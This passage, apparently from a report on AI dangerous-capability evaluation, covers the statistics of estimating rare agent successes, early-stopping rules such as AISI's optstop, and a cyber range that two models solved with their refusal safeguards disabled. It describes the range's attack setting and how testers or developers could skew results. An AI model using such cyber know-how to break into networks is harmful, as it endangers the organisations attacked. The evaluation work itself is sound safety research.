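| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The main reason is that agents often reach the goal by a route the tester did not plan. On the folder puzzles, the agent found the final answer in 79% of full attempts but completed all the steps in order in only 46%. The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose steps have a natural order, so the bias could be larger for tasks such as attacking a company network, where an intruder may have many ways in.

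The program task gave the most worrying result for a safety tester because it had the lowest pass rate. The milestone method estimated that rate at 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, but the agent succeeded in three of 100 full attempts. At $40.18 per attempt, each success would cost about $40,000 at the estimated rate and about $1,300 at the observed rate. Three successes are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the method clearly underestimated the success rate, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

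Multiplying the pass rates of separate steps can also give a wrong estimate if the steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent has the key idea in 10% of attempts, and that idea solves both steps of a task. Separate tests might show a 10% pass rate for each step, which multiply to an estimate of 1%, although the true pass rate for the whole task is 10%.

### When every try at every step fails

If the model fails all its tries at one step, multiplying the observed pass rates for each step gives zero. To avoid this, Phuong and colleagues first assumed that every pass rate was equally likely, then updated that assumption with the results. On a task with four steps, two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each step, and the resulting upper limit on their chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below one in 2,700.

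In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what the same 40 failures could show about an attacker who keeps trying. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass all four steps in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between.

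Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each attempt at a single step as one try. If a failure erases all progress, the 40 observed failures support a limit of at least 169 tries, which a computer-assisted proof raises to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten.

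The reason is that ten failures at each step are compatible with a pass rate of about 8.8% per step. With B tries, the chance of completing the task is then

- at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, if each failure sends the agent back to the start
- the probability of at least four successes in B tries, if the agent keeps its progress.

For 100 tries, the first formula gives 0.6% and the second gives 98%. The same record of failures is therefore reassuring about the first kind of attack but provides almost no evidence about the second. Many network intrusions probably resemble the second kind, because an intruder can often reuse a stolen password.

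Even the more favourable limit relies on three strong assumptions: the prepared starting points are at least as favourable to the agent as the situations it would reach on its own, there is no other route to the goal, and the agent does not get better as it goes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that testing the steps does not check any of these assumptions.

### Letting an expert choose the next action

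Expert best-of-N is meant for steps that the model never passes alone. Each time the agent has to act, the model proposes N possible actions, which the tester ranks from the one the model considers most probable to the least. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated pass rate by 1/(i(i + 1)):

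pass rate = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

If the expert picks the first, second and first proposals in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%. The factors come from information theory. They get smaller further down the list, because choosing a later proposal counts as more help from the expert, and over an infinite list they add up to one.

The method is flawed because the factor is never higher than 1/2, even if every proposal would have worked. A model that does everything right in an eight-step task gets an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues found this when they asked GPT-3.5 to double a number repeatedly. It succeeded in 96% of full attempts, but expert best-of-N put its pass rate at 0.4%. The method underestimated the pass rate on all ten tasks, by factors ranging from about 4 to more than 400, and its estimates had little connection to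 the true rates.

A different formula would not fully solve the problem. Adding a trivial step to an easy task lowers the estimate without making the task harder, so with enough of these steps an easy task scores the same as a hard one. The correct weight for each choice would be the probability that the model takes that action by itself, divided by the probability that the expert selects it. Neither probability can be calculated from the action's position on a list.

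The method also takes a lot of expert time, since a person has to read up to N proposals at every step. It can still show that a model is able to produce each action in an attack, which is useful evidence about what a skilled person could do with the model's help. The tester should report that as a result about assisted use and not convert it into a pass rate.

### Forecasting from the most successful prompts

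A different approach extrapolates from a pattern in the results of a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model is to give dangerous information when it receives far more prompts than a developer can test. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted response, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the maximum in a larger set of prompts.

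The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If p(n) is the highest probability to expect among n prompts, the method assumes that

−ln p(n) = K × n^(−g)

where K and g are constants that the tester fits to the data. Suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 prompts and 0.1% among 1,000. The value of −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and 2% among 100,000.

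Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Of their forecasts of the highest probability, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Overestimates are usually safer for this purpose. But a factor of ten is the difference between $224 and $2,240 per success, and ten prompts provide little evidence for a forecast. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, although an attacker can learn from failures and write better prompts.

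Cost is the main obstacle to using this method on agents. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model, without generating many answers. Testers can't calculate an agent's pass rate on a long task this way, so they have to run the task many times. Making 100 attempts at each of 1,000 variations of the encryption challenge, or 100,000 attempts in total, would cost $381,000. At $2,600 per attempt, it would cost $260 million.

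### Predicting success over many attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast the share of tasks that a model will solve at least once in k attempts, when the tester can afford far fewer than k. They assume that pass rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 100% with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the observed successes and failures, and then calculate

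pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. If α is 1, this simplifies to k/(k + β). Suppose the best fit is α = 1 and β = 99, which corresponds to an average pass rate of 1%. The model would then solve 50% of tasks within 100 attempts and 91% within 1,000. If every task had a pass rate of exactly 1%, it would solve 63% and nearly 100%.

This method predicted results for mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests better than earlier methods. Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier version of the beta method gave forecasts that were too low for large k. Kazdan and colleagues also save money by giving each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. This suits a safety test because the budget goes to the tasks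 where a rare success is most likely to be hidden.

The forecast can be too high if some tasks are impossible for the model. Under a beta distribution, the predicted share of solved tasks always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if the model could never solve half of them. A tester who sees only a few failures cannot tell a pass rate of zero from one of 0.1%, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. The calculation also assumes that every attempt starts afresh. An attacker who carries lessons from one attempt to the next could do better than it predicts. And because the forecast is an average over tasks, the tester cannot use it to identify which dangerous task the model will eventually solve.

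### Estimating rare successes on long tasks

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing another technique, weighted ensemble sampling, from physics. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) adapted it to text. The model starts many answers in parallel, and at regular checkpoints the software copies the most promising ones and drops some of the others. The software gives each answer a weight to correct for the copying, and the estimated success rate is the total weight of the successful answers.

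Suppose a tester starts 100 attempts with a weight of 1% each, and four look promising at the checkpoint. The tester replaces those four, which together carry 4% of the weight, with 50 copies weighted 0.08% each, and keeps 50 places for the rest. If five of the copies succeed and nothing else does, the estimated pass rate is 5 × 0.08%, or 0.4%. At that rate, 100 ordinary attempts would most likely produce no successes.

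The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester judges which attempts are promising, a great advantage over Google DeepMind's methods. An agent that takes an unexpected route still counts if it reaches the goal. But a single estimate can be far off, and the savings depend on how well the tester judges attempts at the checkpoints. In a test with an event that occurred about once in 80,000 answers, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that judged unfinished answers only by their toxicity so far was less than half as efficient. Liu and colleagues got their best results by using the model's internal activity, which outside testers often cannot see. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) had still described direct sampling as the standard method for estimating rare answers to a single prompt.

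These experiments used short texts. To do the same with an agent, a tester would need to save and copy the whole state of the simulated network and the agent's memory. Completed steps could then show which attempts are promising, but recent tests suggest that early progress is an unreliable guide on long tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the strongest models completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. Extra spending mostly increased partial progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where an attempt costs $10.80 on average, also found that agents often run out of time after completing part of the work. A tester who predicted success on later steps only from success rates on early ones would probably underestimate some models and overestimate others.

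*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) warns against treating an agent that never reached a step as having failed it. If six of 20 attempts reach the fourth step and three pass it, the success rate for that step is 50%, not 15%. But if the rates for all the steps come only from full attempts, multiplying them gives the same overall success rate as counting the successes directly. The milestone method gains precision from extra attempts that start partway through the task, so it needs good starting points.

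The notes an agent starts from may also affect its results. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents that periodically restarted from a summary of their own work on software flaws. When DeepSeek had declared a goal impossible in its summary, it later achieved that goal 10.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% when it had not. For another model, MiMo, the rates were 13.7% and 28.7%. Agents may have written more pessimistic notes about harder cases, but in 61 cases an agent achieved a goal after declaring it impossible. A tester who starts every attempt from the same discouraging summary could therefore miss a real ability. If the tester instead starts from an expert's clean solution, the next step might be easier than it would be in a real attack.

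For a long cyberattack, the milestone method still seems the most practical of these options, if the tester treats its result as probably too low. It has at least been tried on agents, and its cost does not double each time the pass rate halves. Combining it with full attempts would reduce the risk of missing an unplanned route. With $52,000 for the task that costs $2,600 per attempt, a tester could spend half on ten full attempts and half on ten tries at each of the five steps. The full attempts would have only a 16% chance of including a success, but the tester could learn from the failures whether the agent was following the planned steps or trying another route.

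## AISI's optstop and other rules for stopping a test early

A tester who plans ten full attempts at $2,600 each commits $26,000 before seeing any results. If the first attempt succeeds, it shows that the model can do the task, and the other nine can't change that. A long run of failures may also be enough to reach a conclusion before all ten attempts are made. In a sequential test, the tester uses the results so far to decide whether to make another attempt. Such tests can be much cheaper, but a tester who stops whenever the results look convincing and then applies ordinary statistics will be wrong more often than those statistics imply.

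### How repeated looks inflate error

Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards for any model with a pass rate above 10% on some task, and a model's true pass rate is exactly 10%. One tester gives the model 20 attempts and reports a rate above 10% only if a model at 10% would get that many successes or more less than 5% of the time. That takes at least five successes, which this model will get by luck in 4.3% of tests.

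Another tester repeats the calculation after every attempt and stops as soon as the result is significant. Two successes in the first three attempts are enough, as are three in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 20. The probability that the model reaches at least one of these thresholds by chance is 9.1%, so checking after every attempt more than doubles the error rate. The rate keeps rising if the tester makes more attempts. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

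Checking the results again after more attempts can also make a dangerous model seem safe, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to ask for those attempts. By the usual calculation, 29 straight failures exclude a pass rate of 10%, and so does one success in 46 attempts. Suppose a tester plans 29 attempts, sees one success, and adds 17 more in the hope of a better result. A model with a 10% pass rate will get through one of the two checks 7.2% of the time.

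### Stopping at the first success

If the only question is whether a model can do a task at all, the tester can stop at the first success. Checking the result after every attempt does no harm here, because a genuine success on any attempt shows that the model can do the task. If the model has a 30% pass rate and the tester allows up to ten attempts, the test will use 3.2 attempts on average. At the $85 that AISI pays for a long attempt on The Last Ones, that costs about $275, compared with $850 for all ten attempts.

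If all ten attempts fail, the usual detection limit of 26% still applies, because the tester made the same ten attempts that a fixed design would have required.

The observed share of successes, however, is now biased upward, because the test always ends on a success. If the tester keeps going until one arrives, the average reported share is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

where p is the true pass rate. This gives 26% for a model with a pass rate of 10%, and 4.7% for one with a pass rate of 1%. A tester who waits for several successes can correct the bias. After stopping at the r-th success on attempt n, the unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(n − 1). A third success on attempt 30 therefore gives 6.9%, not 10%.

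With only one success, the correction is useless because it estimates the pass rate as zero unless the first attempt succeeds. The tester can report an interval instead. If the first success comes on the eighth attempt, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 0.3% to 41%.

The total spent up to the first success is a better guide than the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the total spent is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost per success. The estimate is very noisy, with a typical error about as large as the cost itself, but it does not make the model look systematically more or less dangerous.

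This rule also prevents most comparisons between models. If AISI had stopped at the first success on The Last Ones, it could not have reported that one version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten and the next version six times.

### Wald's test

A regulator may care less about whether a model can ever succeed than about whether success is rare or fairly common. At $2,600 per attempt, a 1% pass rate means an expected cost of $260,000 per success, and a 10% pass rate means $26,000. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method in 1945 that suits such a choice, the sequential probability ratio test. After every attempt, the tester calculates how much better one pass rate explains the results than the other:

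ratio = (0.10/0.01)ˢ × (0.90/0.99)ᶠ

Here s is the number of successes so far and f is the number of failures. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 10 and each failure divides it by 1.1.

The tester chooses two error rates in advance. α is the chance of concluding 10% when the truth is 1%, and β is the chance of the opposite mistake. The test ends in favour of 10% when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and in favour of 1% when it falls to β/(1 − α). With both error rates at 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19.

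Thirty-one straight failures bring the ratio below 1/19 and end the test with the conclusion that the rate is 1%. Two successes are enough for the opposite conclusion if no more than 17 failures come before the second. A single success cancels out about 24 failures, so the tester then needs 56 failures instead of 31 to conclude that the rate is 1%.

A fixed design with the same error limits needs 61 attempts, and three or more successes count as evidence for a 10% success rate. The table compares the number of attempts each design needs.

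| Design | Attempts | At $10 each | At $2,600 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 61 | $610 | $158,600 |
| Wald's test, every attempt fails | 31 | $310 | $80,600 |
| Wald's test, average if the pass rate is 1% | about 40 | $400 | $104,000 |
| Wald's test, average if the pass rate is 10% | about 24 | $240 | $62,400 |

No other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average at either of the two pass rates. *AgentAssay* applied the method to software agents and reports 78% fewer attempts than a test with a fixed number. Its attempts cost about three cents each, so its result is weak evidence of how the method works when each attempt takes days.

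A verdict of "1%" means only that the results fit a 1% pass rate much better than a 10% pass rate. A model with a 4% pass rate could get either verdict, after about 50 attempts on average. The test also has no maximum length. Two widely spaced successes can stretch it to 82 attempts, or $213,200 at the higher price. A tester with a limited budget has to cap the number of attempts and say beforehand what to conclude if the test reaches the cap.

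### Looking only a few times

Wald's test assumes that the tester sees each result before starting the next attempt. If attempts last 19 days, as the longest MirrorCode attempt did, 31 of them in a row would take 589 days. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients enrol in groups and their results take time to arrive. Group-sequential designs let researchers check the results a few times, usually at times fixed in advance, and use stricter limits at each check to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

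Checking the results at five evenly spaced points with an ordinary 5% test would raise the false-positive rate to about 14%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design prevents this by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at every check. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design makes stopping at the first check nearly impossible but raises the p-value threshold to 4.1% by the last. Their design needs fewer samples if the test runs to the end, while Pocock's saves more samples when the difference is large.

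In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's design to records of 206 models that answer questions about images. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 percentage points took 80% fewer questions than the full benchmark. In comparisons of 1,000 pairs of strong models, a fixed sample of 1,200 questions could separate 55% of the pairs, while the sequential design separated 76% because it kept testing when the two models' scores were close.

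Arviv and colleagues offer several criteria for stopping a test early. A regulator would probably be most interested in threshold crossing, which ends the test once a score is clearly above or below a set level. When they used it to discard models scoring under 60 points, testing all the models took 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% without it.

Their method relies on averages following a bell curve, and it starts with 600 questions and adds 100 at a time. Neither is realistic for long agent attempts. But a tester can build a small group-sequential design directly from the binomial formula. The following one distinguishes 1% from 10% with a single pause:

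- Run 35 attempts at the same time. With no successes, conclude that the pass rate is low. With three or more, conclude that it is high.
- With one or two successes, run another 31 attempts, and conclude that the rate is high if the total reaches three.

The chance of a wrong answer is 4.9% if the true pass rate is 10%, and 2.6% if it is 1%. The test uses about 44 attempts on average and never more than 66. At $2,600 per attempt, the average cost is about $114,000, which is $10,000 more than Wald's test if the pass rate is 1%. In return, the test takes at most 38 days when each attempt takes 19, provided the tester can run 35 attempts at once.

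### Results that stay valid however often the tester looks

A tester may not know in advance how many times they will be able to check the results. A developer might extend access by two days, or a fault might end the test early. E-processes and confidence sequences remain valid whenever the test stops.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a claim, and the easiest way to understand it is as a gambler's money. Take the claim that a model's pass rate is at least 10%. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every attempt, multiplying the money by 1.1 after a failure and by 0.1 after a success. If the pass rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

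0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

so the gambler can expect no profit. If the rate is higher, the gambler can expect to lose. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. When the money does reach $20, the tester can reject the claim at the 5% level, no matter how many times anyone has looked. Here that takes 32 straight failures. A fixed test would take 29, so the freedom to look at any time costs only three more attempts.

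A tester builds a confidence sequence by making such bets against every possible pass rate at once. At each moment, the tester keeps the range of rates against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. In 95% of tests, the true rate stays in this range throughout, so the tester can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

Several papers from 2026 measure what these methods save on language-model tests:

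*CELEUS* (2026) estimated scores to within 2.5 points on three large sets of questions, using 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a standard e-process. It also tested an earlier method whose intervals were supposed to miss the true value 5% of the time, but missed it 16.1% of the time in a simulation designed to expose the problem. *CELEUS* reduces only the grading, because the model still has to answer every question first, so it would save almost nothing on a cyber task that a program grades automatically.

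*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents a way to find the best five of 15 models, or to check whether one particular model is among them, using fewer answers from the models. The method stops questioning a model once its position is clear and resumes if that position comes into doubt. It also compares models on the same question, so a hard question that lowers everyone's score does not distort the result. Compared with an existing sequential method that also drops settled models, it used 36% to 38% fewer answers to find the top five and 46% to 68% fewer to check a single model. A public tester could use it to decide which new models to put through an expensive test, though a high rank does not show that a model is dangerous.

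More elaborate methods are not always better. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of older models to pick the most informative questions for a new one. On some simulated data, choosing questions at random narrowed the range faster. The elaborate methods did worse when their predictions about the new model were wrong and when they gave some questions a very small chance of selection.

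In all of these studies, the tester draws on a fixed set of questions, but safety testers often invent a new attack when the last one fails. Zhou and colleagues developed e-processes for this kind of search, in which a tester looks for types of input that an AI system handles badly. A tester who already knew where the weakness was could use 15 to 25 cases to prove that it existed.

A tester who searches freely for a working attack can report a success at once but has to finish the search before reporting that nothing was found. In such a search, a valid test with a 5% error rate provably has at most a 5% chance of passing even a sound system before the tester has used up the planned budget, because the tester's next idea might still work. Wald's test can clear a model early only because the task stays the same.

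### How optstop decides that an estimate is good enough

AISI released optstop, its own software for stopping tests early, in August 2026. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains that optstop works with AISI's Inspect software and stops a test when the estimate is precise enough, rather than trying to decide between two hypotheses.

The software measures precision with a Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the results and the assumptions made beforehand. In the main validation, it stopped when the interval was less than five percentage points wide.

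Optstop applies this rule at two levels. It can stop repeating a question once the model's success rate on it is clear, and it can stop a whole group of questions once the group's average is clear. The group estimate uses partial pooling, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend. A second rule ends the test if the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wide, so a report should state which rule ended the test.

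To measure the savings, Pilditch ran nine complete tests and recorded where optstop would have stopped each one. Each test had about 200 questions with ten answers per question, or about 2,000 planned attempts. Optstop would have cut between 57% and 97% of these attempts, and 81% on average. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

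Tests with continuous scores had the largest savings, 93% to 97%. Savings were 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail questions, the type most like capture-the-flag tasks. A continuous score contains more information than a pass or fail, so fewer scores are needed.

A narrow interval can still miss the true rate. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The simulation used fixed numbers of questions, so early stopping did not cause this shortfall. Pilditch argues that a Bayesian interval means the same thing regardless of why the tester stopped, and presents optstop as a guarantee of precision, not long-run accuracy. That is reasonable for routine measurement, but a regulator who wants to limit how often it wrongly clears a model has more reason to use Wald's test or an e-process.

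### The safeguard near zero

Stopping a test once the estimate is precise can miss rare successes. After a long run of failures, the interval around the estimate is narrow and close to zero, so the software may stop just before the first success. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it against the limit. If the limit is five percentage points, the actual width has to fall below one point.

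Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the software stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the software stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. Stronger versions used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 attempts and improved the estimate only slightly.

The estimate of 2.7% is too high, probably because the software starts by assuming that rates near 50% are most likely. An overestimate is the safer mistake, but stopping after 120 attempts also raises the chance of seeing no successes. If the successes were spread evenly, a model with a 0.65% pass rate would have a 46% chance of showing none in 120 attempts, compared with 0.3% in 910.

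The default settings may give less protection than this simulation suggests. Pilditch set the safeguard to switch on below an estimated rate of 10%, while the released software uses 1%. If the software checks the estimate it reports, 2.7% would be too high to trigger the safeguard, and the test would still end after 120 attempts. The nine main tests do not show whether this happens, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5% and the safeguard never switched on. A tester looking for rare successes should probably raise the trigger to 10%.

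The group rule can also skip questions completely, which brings back the risk of testing fewer tasks. In four of the nine tests, the software would have stopped after 54 to 152 of the 200 questions.

### What carries over to long agent attempts

The validation used school and university questions, general knowledge and writing exercises, where each answer costs very little. Most agent tests are too small for the same rule to save anything. If a model passed a single cyber range 30% of the time, it would need about 1,580 attempts before a 97% interval was less than five percentage points wide. Those attempts would cost about $134,000 at $85 each. AISI made ten attempts, so the rule would never have stopped that test early.

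Even when every attempt fails, optstop needs many attempts before it ends a test. If all pass rates are considered equally likely beforehand, 68 straight failures narrow the interval to five percentage points, and 348 narrow it to one. At $2,600 per attempt, those tests would cost $177,000 and $905,000. For a single expensive task, it makes more sense to stop at the first success or to choose between two pass rates. Optstop is more useful for large collections of short tasks, such as AISI's capture-the-flag suite, where the money saved could pay for a few long attempts.

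Any stopping rule saves less when attempts run at the same time. In one check of optstop, a replay put the stopping point at attempt 247, but a live test ended at 259 because other attempts were already under way. An overrun of 12 attempts costs almost nothing when each attempt is a question, but it would cost $31,200 on MirrorCode at the highest price.

A more serious problem is that successes tend to finish sooner than failures. On Irregular's network challenge, for example, successful attempts cost about a sixth as much as failed ones. Suppose a tester starts 20 attempts together, six succeed within five days, and the other 14 run for 19 days and fail. On the fifth day, the tester has six successes from six finished attempts, although the final success rate will be 30%. The tester can avoid this by analysing results in the order the attempts started, or by waiting for the whole batch to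 finish.

Order also matters for optstop, which assumes that questions arrive in random order. Inspect does not shuffle them unless the tester turns shuffling on. When Pilditch replayed the tests scored from 0 to 10 in shuffled orders, the savings rose from 57–92% to about 96%.

All the designs that count failures, including Wald's test and the bets described above, assume that attempts are independent. A broken tool, an overloaded connection or a misleading instruction can make every attempt fail together. A model with a 10% pass rate has a 3.8% chance of failing 31 times in a row. If there is also a 10% chance that a hidden fault blocks every attempt, the chance of 31 straight failures rises to 13%. A few attempts with a different scaffold might help detect such a fault, and so would an easy task that the model is known to pass, but checking the results more often would not.

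### Moving attempts to the tasks still in doubt

Money saved on one task can pay for more attempts at another. The best way to divide it depends on the purpose of the test. For the most precise average score, Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the standard rule, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The number of attempts at each task should be proportional to

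weight × √(p(1 − p)) / √c

where the weight is the task's share of the final score, p is its pass rate and c is the cost of an attempt. If two equally important tasks both have a 50% pass rate but cost $10 and $2,600 per attempt, the tester should make about 16 cheap attempts for every expensive one.

For dangerous capabilities, this rule has the same flaw as keeping only medium-difficulty tasks. When each attempt costs the same, a task with a 1% pass rate gets only a fifth as many attempts as one with a 50% pass rate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compares ways of choosing software agents on a fixed budget. One strategy it includes has the same bias because it prioritizes tasks with estimated success rates of 30% to 70%.

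A much simpler rule for a tester looking for new capabilities is to stop each task at its first success and spend the remaining attempts on the unsolved tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks and 100 attempts, and the model succeeds on half of its attempts at five easy tasks and 3% of its attempts at five hard ones. With ten attempts at each task, it has a 26% chance of solving any given hard task. If the tester stops at the first success, the easy tasks use about ten attempts in total, which leaves at least 18 for each hard task. The chance of solving a given hard task rises to 42% or more with the same 100 attempts.

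Evaluators could also weight tasks by how much harm a success would imply. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes something similar for the failures of ordinary agents, repeating the scenarios that seem most likely to reveal a serious failure. It reports discoveries per dollar as well as per attempt, which would show whether a few expensive tasks were using up the budget.

Adaptive allocation makes it harder to draw conclusions about each kind of danger separately. Hait shows that guaranteeing a separate result for each of N equally important categories takes at least N times as many attempts as guaranteeing only the overall average. A tester who wants reliable results for ten kinds of attack may need over ten times the budget of one who wants a single score.

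### What a tester should fix before the first attempt

A regulator can't tell from a final score whether the tester stopped because the rule required it or because the result was convenient. Before starting, the tester therefore has to write down the question, the pass rates that would count as low and high, and the acceptable error rates. The plan should also list the model version, scaffold, token limit, tasks and task weights. Hait stresses that the weights define what the test measures, while the tester can still decide during the test which task to attempt next.

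What else the tester must fix in advance depends on the method. A group-sequential design requires the tester to set the number of looks at the data beforehand. An e-process does not, but the tester must choose each bet before seeing the result it concerns. Kuang and Xia also fix the model in question and the size of the top group before they begin. For a search in which the tester invents new attacks, Zhou and colleagues advise setting a larger minimum budget when the stakes are high or the weakness is likely to be rare.

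The plan also needs rules for counting attempts in which the agent crashes, refuses the task, reaches its token limit or is still running when the test ends. If the tester sets these rules after seeing the other results, the error rates no longer hold, even with a method that lets testers check the results as often as they like during the test.

Other people should be able to check afterwards that the tester followed the plan. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on agents that play games with hidden information, suggests publishing the results up to the stopping point, the stopping rule, the time of the first look and the statistical settings, so that a third party can recompute the reported intervals. A public tester may be unable to publish the details of a cyber task, but the order of successes and failures reveals very little about how to carry out an attack.

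Someone also has to keep the plan where neither the tester nor the developer can change it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, proposes that national institutes such as AISI run a secure register and have independent experts review each method before data collection begins. It also recommends giving studies at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and accepting a claim of safety only if the results fall within limits set beforehand.

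Methods that allow stopping at any time are especially useful when the developer controls access. If a developer withdraws a model after two early successes, a confidence sequence is still valid, because it does not depend on why the test ended. It offers no protection if the developer commissions several tests and publishes only the best result. If five testers each have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A regulator could find out what happened in the other four tests only if a register listed all five.

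## Zero Energy: the cost of building a test that is hard enough

Stopping rules save money on attempts, but they can't help when the test has become too easy. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that had taken five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its attempts, and an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

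### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, the builders left a chain of weaknesses for the agent to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the new aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit an attack route that nobody planted.

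*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that guards individual machines. The agent starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details. It is told to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research system and gets no other guidance. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

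| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest attempt, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt early. At the median prices, the 23 successes cost about $6,700 in total.

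GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million-token limit AISI had used for its shorter cyber tasks would have cut off at least half of these successes.

### What the conditions do to the result

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the results do not show what an ordinary user of the public version could do. AISI also switched off internet access, which a real attacker would have.

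Other conditions made the attack easier. The range had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI turned off one set of Windows defences because it worked badly inside a simulated machine. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to search.

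The most important problem was a misconfigured router. It let the agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so the agent could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI therefore treats the agents as having started with a foothold in the network.

The 12 successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from that starting point, but because of this mistake they are much weaker evidence that it could break in from outside. Repeating an attempt reduces the uncertainty due to luck, but every attempt used the same network with the same faulty router. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

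According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Cheap to confirm, expensive to rule out

Twelve successes in 12 attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the interval starts at 72%.

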